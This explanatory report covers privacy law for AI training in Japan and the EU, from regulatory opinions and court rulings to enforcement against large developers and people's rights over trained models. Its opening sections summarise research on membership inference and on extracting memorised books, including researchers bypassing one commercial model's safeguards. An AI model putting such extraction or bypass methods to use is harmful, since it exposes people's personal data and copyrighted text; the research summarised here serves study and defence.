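Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. The attacker compares how well the model predicts the record with how well similar models not trained on it do. Suppose a clinic for alcohol addiction trains a model on its patients' letters. Anyone who can show that a man's letter was in the training set learns that he was a patient, even if the model never reproduces a word of it.

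The clearest recent evidence of memorisation comes from novels. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely they were to produce the next 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time, compared with 4.4% for a similar-sized model from the first Llama generation. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

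Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) by giving each the start of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

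These studies show that parameters can hold long passages of text and that commercial safeguards don't always stop a model from reproducing them. They don't show that a chatbot can recite an ordinary patient's history, because a discharge letter, unlike Harry Potter, may appear in the training data only once. The people most exposed are probably those whose details appear on many websites, and those in small datasets that a developer runs through a model repeatedly during fine-tuning.

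The evidence on membership inference is more reassuring. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues trained models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, along with many comparison models, on web text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their attack scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions. That score is an average, so the attack may still work well on a few unusual records.

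The risk also depends on the type of model. The Osaka developer's forecasts of green tea sales, made from records without names or card numbers, are unlikely to reveal anything about a customer, but a language model fine-tuned on the supermarket's complaints might.

### What the Diet was told

Expert witnesses in both houses said that training a foundation model (a large general model that others adapt) does not anonymise the training data. They argued that training on personal data does not automatically produce a model free of personal data, and that people may still be able to restore the data or infer who was in it.

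The government replied that the exemption requires developers to process the data until it is no longer information about an individual. It said the result was therefore more general than the pseudonymised or anonymised records the APPI already regulates, so the risk of re-identification was extremely low.

This reply comes close to assuming the point that the witnesses disputed. A law can require a model to contain no information about individuals, but the requirement doesn't remove what the model has memorised. A model may be more general than an anonymised table overall and still reproduce a sentence containing a name that the table would have left out.

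The government also addressed what happens if personal data does remain in a trained model. Watanabe reports that, besides the planned safeguards against restoring the original data, the government said that anyone who improperly restores the data will be acquiring personal information by improper means, and that using it for another purpose will breach the exemption. These rules should deter companies from deliberately extracting patient records, but they do little to prevent a model from reproducing a phone number by accident.

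Japan's government also accepted that no general technique can prove that a model has completely erased someone's information. It therefore chose to rely on guidelines, agreements between the parties and investigations after the event, rather than advance reviews and compulsory outside audits.

The government's most important concession to developers was that they would not automatically be in breach of the exemption or owe a surcharge if a link to someone survived, provided they had processed the data as required and taken reasonable technical measures. Its examples of why a link could survive were rare combinations of characteristics, unstructured text and membership inference.

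This answer is sensible, since nobody can guarantee that a large model has memorised nothing. But it depends on how carefully the developer worked, while the definition of statistics creation depends on what the developer produces. If a patient shows that a model reproduces her diagnosis, the developer may escape a penalty, but the answer doesn't settle whether the developer may keep selling the model.

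The two houses responded in the third item of their resolutions. The lower house mentioned only the risk of matching the results with other information. The upper house gave matching as one example and added the risk that models themselves identify people or infer sensitive facts. Watanabe attributes this addition to the witnesses' testimony. He expects developers will have to test what their models reveal as well as clean the data that goes in.

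The reference to inference covers more than memorisation. A model that has memorised nothing might still be used to infer from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant, even if she was never in the training data. The second step of the argument would then be true, but the third would not follow, because purely general patterns can also harm people.

### Privacy-enhancing technologies

The government hopes to reduce these risks with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let companies analyse data while exposing less personal information. It told the Diet that Japan was technically strong in this field and that the PPC would study how well these technologies work and how to encourage businesses to use them. Both resolutions call for suitable incentives, and the upper house's also calls for research and active promotion. Watanabe advises companies to combine several methods because each protects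 data at a different stage.

| Method | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Masking before sharing | Removes names and other identifiers | Other details may still identify someone |
| Synthetic data | Replaces real records with invented ones that have similar statistics | The software that invents them may have memorised real records |
| Federated learning | Keeps each company's data on its own computers and shares only changes to the model | The finished model can still memorise |
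| Secure computation | Runs calculations on encrypted data | The result may still reveal something about a person |
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise so that no single record has much effect | The model is less accurate |
| Output filters | Block personal information in a model's answers | The information stays in the parameters |
| Unlearning | Tries to make a trained model forget certain data | Nobody can generally prove that it worked |

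Differential privacy addresses memorisation most directly because it gives a mathematical guarantee. Let D be a training set, D′ the same set with one record removed, and A the training method. For any set S of possible models, the method must satisfy:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance, δ. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether that record was in the training data.

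Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in 2025. It set ε at no more than 2, which limits the factor to about 7.4, and found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with passages from the training data. But Google said the model was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covered each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so it is weaker for someone whose details appear in thousands of sequences.

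If the PPC required differential privacy for every model, the exemption would be much less attractive to developers of general language models. The PPC could more reasonably expect it from a hospital's partner training a small model on data from 200,000 patients.

### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

The second step matters more in Japan than in the EU. In Japan, building a model that contains information about individuals may not count as statistics creation, and the developer could lose the exemption. In the EU, the GDPR applies to such a model, but the developer can still justify it as a legitimate interest. European regulators can therefore accept that some models contain personal data without banning them.

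In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that not every trained model is anonymous. Some models are never anonymous, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. Others may have "absorbed" personal data into their parameters, so regulators must examine them case by case.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from its parameters is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. This must be true for every person in the training data. Regulators consider all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access, is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only employees can use.

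The EDPB expects developers to document how they chose and filtered their data, whether they used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against known attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resists that kind of attack. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the model is anonymous, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Reasonable measures may protect a developer in Japan even if personal data remains in the model, whereas in the EU they count as evidence that no personal data remains.

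The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) developed the test further in July 2026. The guidelines were a draft, open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). One of their checks resembles differential privacy. If a model supports the same conclusion about a person whether or not that person's records were in the data, the conclusion comes from knowledge of the population and doesn't make the model personal data.

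For example, a bank might learn from old loans that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and use this to predict whether a new applicant will repay. The prediction is personal data about her, but the original dataset can still be anonymous. The same reasoning would apply to the model that guesses whether a shopper is pregnant. So the risk that Japan's upper house asked the PPC to consider is not covered by the European test for anonymity, but by the rules on how companies use a model.

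Under the draft, regulators can also generally assume that people obey a legal ban on re-identifying individuals, unless there is evidence that nobody enforces it or that people have ignored it before. Regulators can rely less on a ban in a contract, because the parties can change or disregard it. On this view, the PPC's planned rules against restoring data would give more assurance than a promise in a licence agreement. The EDPB adds that AI agents will probably make re-identification cheaper and quicker, so a model that is anonymous today may not stay anonymous.

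### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's regulator, the HmbBfDI, argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models store no personal data. In its example, the name "Mia Müller" becomes the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model holds only numbers that describe how such fragments relate to one another. The regulator argued that, unlike an IP address or an exam script, these fragments and numbers do not point to a person.

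This argument would also imply that a scanned medical file on a hospital's computer is not personal data, since none of the ones and zeros that make it up is about the patient. The file is personal data because a computer can turn them back into her diagnosis. The HmbBfDI rejected a similar comparison with encryption because a key restores an encrypted text in full, whereas nothing can restore a whole training set from a model. That is true, but recovering a single sentence about the patient can be enough to reveal her diagnosis.

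The regulator's second argument, about effort, is better. Under the Court of Justice's case law, information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI said that attacks on models need expertise, may be illegal in Germany, and usually require the original training data to check whether the output is real or invented. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted thousands of training passages from ChatGPT for about $200. The HmbBfDI replied that the $200 covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or their comparison of the results with nine terabytes of text.

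This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. In the 2026 study, two of the four chatbots reproduced most of a novel in response to simple requests. Some people can also check an answer without the training data, as when a woman recognises her own address in a chatbot's reply.

Not all German authorities have agreed with Hamburg. Baden-Württemberg's regulator said in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from data in numerical form, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. In November 2025 a Munich court held, in a copyright case against OpenAI, that the company's models contained song lyrics because simple prompts produced them. Copyright law applies a different test from the GDPR, but the court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that parameters are only abstract relationships.

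A developer would be unwise to rely on the Hamburg paper alone, because the EDPB expects national regulators to take the utmost account of its opinion.

### Personal for one company and not for another

Whether a model contains personal data may also depend on who holds it. The leading case, EDPS v SRB, arose from a bank failure rather than from AI. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but had not told the shareholders and creditors that it would. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who found that the agency had broken its duty to inform them.

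The Court of Justice ruled on the case in September 2025. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), a press release, it reached three conclusions:

- a personal opinion is information about the person who expresses it;
- coded data is not personal data for everyone in all cases, because coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone;
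- the agency still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the comments.

*Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, says the ruling explicitly confirms the "relative" approach to personal data. The European Commission also tried to write this approach into the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus.

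If the same approach applies to models, a model could be personal data for its developer, which still has the training set, and anonymous for a customer with no realistic way of extracting personal data from it. Under the EDPB's draft, however, data also becomes personal for a company that is likely to pass it to someone who can identify the people in it. So a firm that uses a model only for its own staff could benefit from the relative approach, but one that offers the model to the public would also have to consider what its users can extract.

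### Deploying someone else's model

A company that deploys another developer's model usually knows little about how the developer trained it. If the training was unlawful, Hamburg's regulator would hold only the developer responsible. The EDPB's position is less favorable to the deploying company and depends on whether personal data remains in the model.

| Situation | Consequence for later use |
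|---|---|
| The developer uses the model itself, and personal data remains in it | Regulators decide case by case; the unlawful training counts against the developer in the balancing test |
| Another company deploys the model, and personal data remains in it | That company must have checked properly whether the developer trained the model unlawfully |
| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself, so the earlier breach does not affect its use |

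In all three situations, regulators can still act against the developer for the training. They can fine it, make it delete some or all of the data, or order it to erase the model if that is proportionate. A company that has built its customer service on that model could then lose the model through no fault of its own.

A travel agency in Lyon that wants to put another company's chatbot on its website should ask where the training data came from and whether any regulator or court has found a breach. If one has, the agency can't claim it didn't know. The check should be more thorough when the risk to the people in the training data is higher, so the agency would have to look harder at a model trained on private messages than at one trained on encyclopaedias. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a declaration that the system complies with EU data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat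 the declaration as proof of compliance.

The agency also has duties that don't depend on the dispute about parameters. Even the HmbBfDI accepts that the GDPR covers a chatbot's inputs and outputs. If the chatbot tells a customer that a named hotel manager has a criminal record, the agency has to deal with the manager's request for correction or deletion. The HmbBfDI also advises companies to keep the developer's safeguards on and add their own filters. If the agency fine-tunes the model on its customers' emails, the agency itself has to justify that training.

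A travel agency in Osaka that only buys a finished model would have less to check than one in the EU, because Article 30-2 has no equivalent of the EDPB's check for such buyers. But the agency must not try to extract people's details from the model, because the government regards improper restoration as a separate breach.

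## How regulators have dealt with large AI developers

European regulators have questioned most of the large AI developers since 2023 and have changed how several of them handle personal data. But no European court seems to have decided, after a full trial, whether any of these companies had a lawful basis for training a general-purpose model. Other developers have to infer what the rules require from emergency orders, negotiated changes, an annulled fine and a few preliminary rulings.

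Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", if a company has its main EU office in one member state, that state's regulator becomes its "lead authority" and handles cases that affect people in several countries. A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so every national regulator can act against it separately. Google, Meta and X have their European headquarters in Ireland, and OpenAI has had a recognised office there since February 2024. Most of the cases have therefore gone to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

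| Developer | Data | Lawful basis claimed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public web pages, licensed data, users' chats | Legitimate interests | A court has annulled Italy's fine; the question of lawful basis is now for Ireland |
| Meta | Adults' public posts and their chats with Meta's AI | Legitimate interests | Training since May 2025 |
| X | Public posts | Legitimate interests | Irish inquiry since April 2025, apparently unfinished |
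| Google | Personal data behind the PaLM 2 model | Not the subject of the inquiry | Irish inquiry since September 2024, apparently unfinished |
| DeepSeek | Users' data; sources of training data unclear | None at first; it denied that EU law applied | Restricted in Italy in 2025; in contact with the DPC |

### Italy and OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened an investigation and soon turned from the bug to the training data. On 30 March it restricted OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy, partly because it saw no lawful basis for training. OpenAI then made ChatGPT unavailable there.

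In its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali reported that OpenAI said its training data came from public web pages, licensed collections, and its own users and paid trainers. The company said it left out sites with large amounts of personal data and removed some personal information during fine-tuning. Users could opt out from the start, but people who had never used ChatGPT could not.

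On 11 April 2023 the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had to stop citing its contract with users as the basis for training on their data and rely on either consent or legitimate interests instead. It also had to explain the training to users and non-users and let both object. If ChatGPT produced false statements about someone, OpenAI had to correct them or, where that was technically impossible, delete the person's data. The remaining conditions covered age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI chose legitimate interests and restored the service on 28 April.

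The investigation continued, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 turnover. More than a third of this, €5.68 million, was for placing the information campaign's newspaper notices without first agreeing their content with the Garante. Another €320,000 was for reporting the bug to the Irish regulator instead of the Garante. The remaining €9 million was a combined amount for problems with the lawful basis, poor privacy information and missing age checks.

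On training, the Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before it started, a narrower finding than the size of the fine suggests. OpenAI said it had relied on legitimate interests all along, but it completed the first draft of its assessment on 24 February 2023, almost three months after launching ChatGPT. The Garante left the DPC to decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training. It remarked, however, that non-users had practically no expectation of such training, which would count against OpenAI in a balancing test.

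#### Why the court annulled the fine

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI without examining any of its findings. The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches OpenAI had completed before that date, and said it had sent the DPC the material on continuing breaches.

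The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The judge added that the Garante's approach would require courts to examine the merits of a case just to determine which regulator could hear it. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to the Irish regulator.

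*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes the reasoning and warns of an enforcement gap around product launches. A company with no EU office could release a chatbot, then open an office in Dublin when regulators start asking questions, which would take the case away from the regulator that began it. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, sees less of a problem, since the case only moves to the Irish regulator, which will presumably deal with it.

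The gap seems real but limited, because the court did not change regulators' emergency powers. The Garante got most of its practical changes, including the opt-out for non-users, through the 2023 restriction and the conditions for lifting it. The ruling mainly weakens the threat of a later penalty, which is one reason to assess the lawful basis before launch.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes OpenAI's €15 million fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action over generative AI in Europe. It omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, partly for lacking a lawful basis. No other large developer seems to have been fined as OpenAI was. The Garante could still appeal when the court annulled OpenAI's fine, and the DPC does not appear to have published any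 finding on OpenAI's lawful basis. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected users' data without valid consent, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*. However, Canadian law relies on consent much more than the GDPR does.

### Meta's training on Facebook and Instagram posts

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults in the EU. It relied on legitimate interests and gave users until 26 June to opt out. In early June noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed consent, had described its purpose too vaguely and had made it needlessly hard to object. The DPC had concerns too. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* reports that Hamburg's regulator supported the DPC, which announced on 14 June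 that Meta had paused the plan.

The pause lasted almost a year. The DPC used it to ask the EDPB for its opinion on AI models, and Meta revised its plan after the opinion came out. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes that followed:

- clearer notices, with notifications to all users in both 2024 and 2025;
- a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and stayed open for more than a year;
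- a longer notice period, and instructions for making all past posts private, which keeps them out of training;
- de-identification, filtering of the training data, and filters on what the model produces;
- updated risk assessments, including the legitimate interests assessment.

Meta started training on 27 May 2025. It still relied on legitimate interests and used public posts unless people objected. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025) that the plan covered past as well as future posts, photos and comments. The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working, but does not seem to have published the result.

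#### The Cologne ruling

noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop on 14 May 2025 and threatened a collective action, but a German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, got to court first. It asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training with an injunction. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, Meta planned to use profile pictures, comments, reviews and activity in public groups, as well as adults' conversations with its AI.

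The court refused the injunction on 23 May. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and could not achieve this equally well by less intrusive means, because it needed large amounts of data that could not be reliably anonymised in full. The court also found that Meta's interests outweighed those of its users, who had known about the plan since 2024 and could object. It therefore saw no need for consent.

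The court treated sensitive data that users had publicly posted about themselves as manifestly made public. For posts about other people, who had published nothing themselves, it drew on case law about search engines and held that the prohibition in Article 9 would apply only once those people asked for removal. This makes large-scale training workable, but it gives little protection to someone like the blogger's sister who takes antidepressants, because she would have to find the post before she could object to Meta's use of it.

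The ruling is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's strict reading of Article 9 in its 2023 Meta judgment. The court also issued it in urgent proceedings, where courts decide quickly and on limited evidence. The parties can still bring a full case, according to heise online. Freshfields (2025) nevertheless call the dismissal convincing, and Taylor Wessing (2025) consider the reasoning important for any company that wants to train on its customers' data. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's similar application for lack of urgency, so it did not rule on the merits.

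Hamburg's regulator had meanwhile opened its own urgent proceedings. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) reports that the regulator wanted to keep Meta from training on German users' data for at least three more months. At the Cologne hearing, the regulator's head, Thomas Fuchs, accepted that training on posts published after mid-2024 could be lawful, presumably because users knew of the plan by then. Hamburg dropped its proceedings after the judgment, saying it preferred a common European approach.

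The DPC's intervention therefore helped Meta as well as its users. If the company had gone ahead in June 2024, it would have had to defend a few weeks' notice and a clumsier form. By May 2025 it could point to a year's warning and safeguards its lead authority had asked for.

### X and Google

X changed its policy in July 2024 so that it could train its Grok models on users' public posts, with the setting switched on by default. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) objected partly because X had started using Europeans' posts in May, before many of them could opt out.

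In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the Irish High Court for an order prohibiting data processing by X. William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report* describes this as the DPC's first use of its power to seek such an order. X promised the court that it would stop using the posts it had processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the promise permanent. The DPC then ended the case.

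Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data* describes an agreement to permanently limit X's use of European users' data, but the limit was narrow. X gave up a particular set of data and could still try to justify training on public posts in future. The agreement also did not settle what should happen to any model already trained on the data.

The Data Protection Commission (2025) returned to the subject on 11 April 2025 with a formal inquiry into the lawfulness and transparency of Grok's training on public posts. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry, into sexualised images that people had apparently made with Grok on X, including images of children. That inquiry concerns what the model produces, so it would matter even if X had trained Grok lawfully.

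The DPC's inquiry into Google is older and narrower. It opened in September 2024, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*, and concerns whether Google had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2. The GDPR requires such an assessment when processing is likely to put people at high risk. Google has already replaced PaLM 2, so a finding against the company would mostly serve as a warning about later models.

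### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

The Chinese company DeepSeek had no EU office when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. The Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, where they got it, on what legal basis they used it and whether they trained on scraped data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante restricted their use of Italian users' data with immediate effect and opened an investigation.

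In May 2025, Berlin's regulator asked DeepSeek to stop transferring users' data to China, make the transfers lawful, or withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so in June the regulator reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act and left the two companies to decide whether to remove them.

Neither step dealt directly with how DeepSeek trained its models, and neither could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so a developer in Milan could run one on their own computers without using the restricted service. Regulators have much less influence over a company that has no office in Europe and says it has no obligations there. But in September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) listed DeepSeek among the companies whose AI it had supervised, so DeepSeek's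 position seems to have softened.

### Supervision before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does most of its work on AI without opening inquiries. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which companies show the DPC new products before launch and it recommends changes. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way, from companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Its published list, which is incomplete, does not name Anthropic. According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that.

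The clearest result came on 4 December 2026, when the Data Protection Commission published its *Statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model training*. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. If a user connects an agent to her email, for example, it can also read what her friends have written. Her friends probably do not know that she uses an agent, so they have no chance to object.

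The companies have now promised not to train on private communications. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. This position is unusually categorical, since regulators in this area normally insist on judging each case separately. Several companies have also promised not to train on special category data, such as health records in a connected app, and talks with others continue.

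These promises could protect people more than any of the changes to Meta's notices, because they rule out a whole category of data without requiring anyone to object. The DPC says it will make sure the companies keep their promises, but it has not named the companies, so journalists and users can't check for themselves.

### Japan's warning to OpenAI

Japan's PPC dealt with OpenAI more gently than Italy's Garante did. It issued a warning under Article 147 of the APPI and published a summary on 2 June 2023, about two months after the Garante's restriction. ChatGPT stayed available in Japan, and the PPC had no power to fine OpenAI. The PPC said it might act again if it found further problems.

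Under the warning, OpenAI had to filter sensitive information out of training sets. It also had to comply if the person concerned or the PPC asked it not to collect such information from a particular site, unless it had a good reason to refuse. The company was not allowed to handle sensitive information in the prompts of users who had opted out of training, and it had to explain in Japanese how it used personal information.

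The 2026 amendment replaces some of these requests and leaves others in place:

| What the PPC asked of OpenAI in 2023 | Under the statistics exemption, once it is in force |
|---|---|
| Get consent before acquiring sensitive information | Not required if the information is public and the developer uses it only for statistics creation |
| Try to keep sensitive information out of what it collects | No longer necessary to avoid the consent rule |
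| Remove or de-identify what gets in before building a training set | Probably continues in some form through the PPC's rules |
| Stop collecting from a site on request | Apparently no equivalent among the exemption's conditions |
| Leave alone sensitive information in opted-out prompts | Unaffected, because prompts are not public |
| Explain in Japanese what it uses personal information for | Continues, with a public notice about the statistics or model as well |

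The change to the consent rule matters most to developers. In 2023 the PPC could say that OpenAI should not have acquired the sensitive data in a training set. Once the exemption applies, the PPC may still ask developers to mask and remove such data, but its reason would be to keep information about individuals out of the finished model.

Losing the right to have a site excluded from data collection may matter more to the people whose data is collected. A patients' forum, or at least one of its members, could have used the 2023 warning to ask OpenAI not to collect data from the forum. The PPC could restore a similar right in its rules. Developers have good reason to keep honouring such requests for now, because the old consent rule applies until the exemption takes effect.

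The exemption's collection rules cover only public information, so they would not let a Japanese developer freely collect the private messages that the DPC has told companies not to use. Japan's Telecommunications Business Act also protects the secrecy of communications, so a messaging service could not assume that the exemption allowed it to give its users' conversations to an AI company.

### How much protection scrutiny has provided

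European regulators have generally changed notices, opt-outs and launch dates without stopping companies from training on people's public posts. ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks, and Meta eventually trained on the kinds of posts it had wanted to use in 2024. No regulator made OpenAI, Meta or X ask for consent.

The year's delay protected only people who used it to object or make their posts private, because Meta trains on old posts as well as new ones. heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* recommends objecting but questions how much it helps. For example, a woman who objects can stop Meta from using her own posts, but she may still appear in a public photograph that her brother shares.

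Penalties have also put little pressure on developers. A court annulled the one fine on a large developer, and the DPC has not announced a fine in either of its inquiries into training. noyb said in September 2025 that the DPC had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had issued to large companies, according to PPC Land. That figure is low partly because of pending appeals, so companies may still have to pay.

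On the other reading, scrutiny has substantially protected people, mostly in ways that fines don't measure. De-identification and output filters make a model less likely to repeat someone's phone number, even if that person has never heard of the objection form. X gave up data it had already begun to use. The promises on private messages cover data that people have much stronger reasons to keep out of a model than a public comment about a restaurant. And since companies bring many products to the DPC before launch, some harmful plans may never become public.

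Most of the evidence for this second reading comes from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) itself, which has an obvious interest in showing that cooperation works. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the regulator's aim as protecting personal data "while facilitating responsible innovation". One of the DPC's three commissioners previously worked for Meta, an appointment that noyb criticised. None of this means the safeguards are ineffective, but the DPC could make its case more convincing by publishing Meta's 2025 report and the names of the companies that dropped their plans for private messages.

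On the available evidence, regulators have had little effect on whether companies train on public data and a larger effect on which other data they use. Their effect on training with public data could still grow, most likely through the Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry into X, in which the commission must decide whether X had a lawful basis for training Grok on public posts.

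## Individual rights and penalties

People can't block AI training by withholding consent when the company doesn't need it. They can still ask what data the company holds about them or demand that it stop using that data, and regulators and courts can act if the company breaks the rules.

### What people can demand in the EU

Under the GDPR, a company that collects data directly from someone must tell them at the time how it will use the data, its lawful basis for doing so, and what rights they have. A company that gets the data elsewhere normally has at most a month to tell them. Scrapers often rely on an exception that applies when notifying each person would take disproportionate effort, but they must then publish the information.

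Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask whether a company holds data about her and get a copy, with details of where the data came from and who received it. The company normally has a month to reply, but it may not know which data is hers. If the Utrecht developer has removed the usernames from its forum posts, which helped it pass the balancing test, each person's posts are harder to find. A woman who once asked about her boiler would have to say which forum she used and roughly what she wrote.

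The right to object, in Article 21, matters most for AI training because it applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interests. The woman has to give reasons relating to her own situation, such as the risk that a violent former partner could recognise her from the posts. The developer must then stop using the posts unless it shows "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, or needs them for a legal claim. This test is harder for the developer than the original balancing test because its interests must now outweigh hers. While the developer considers her objection, she can make it suspend most uses of the posts. If her objection succeeds, Article 17 entitles her to have them erased. Article 17 also covers data that a company has used unlawfully or no longer needs.

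### Removing someone from a trained model

A developer can delete a post from a training set after finding it, but a trained model has no separate entry for the post. Training on the post slightly changed a huge number of parameters, and training on other texts changed the same parameters again.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the post, which can take months and cost millions for a large model. A developer can instead collect deletion requests and leave those posts out of its next model, but people will keep using the current one. Researchers have also proposed splitting the training data into parts and training a separate small model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. This works poorly for language models, which learn more when trained on all the data together.

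Developers can instead try unlearning, but the information may remain in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to keep a model useful. On average, the models kept 21% of what they were supposed to forget. After the researchers compressed them to four bits per parameter, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

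Correcting personal data is no easier. In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without blocking other information about him.

*AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, an article on copyright and privacy in machine learning by Kurita (栗田) of Nagoya University, sets out the argument that people should not be able to remove themselves from training data at all. If people can exclude whatever they like, models may become less accurate and invent more facts, and false information may spread more easily. This worry is reasonable when a politician wants to remove reports of a bribery conviction, but it is a weak reason to keep a private person's account of her divorce, which contributes almost nothing to a model's accuracy. Article 21 of the GDPR allows the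 two cases to be treated differently, because the developer may refuse an objection if it has a strong enough reason.

### Which rights remain in Japan

The APPI gives people rights of access (Article 33), correction (Article 34) and "stop-use" (Article 35), which includes deletion. These rights cover "retained personal data", meaning personal data that the business has authority to disclose, correct or delete.

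Watanabe lists the rules that the statistics exemption lifts, and these three articles are not among them. By contrast, Article 41 of the APPI expressly removes the same rights for pseudonymised information, so the Diet could have done the same here. The rights therefore probably cover customer or patient records that a developer receives under the exemption and keeps in a searchable database.

Developers rarely organise scraped text to let anyone look up a particular person, so much of it may not be "personal data" under the APPI. Article 30-2(14) extends the act's security duties to information collected under the exemption, which suggests that the drafters expected some of that information not to be personal data. Watanabe mentions no similar extension of the rights of access, correction and stop-use. The blogger's sister may therefore have no right to see the sentence about her antidepressants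 or have it deleted.

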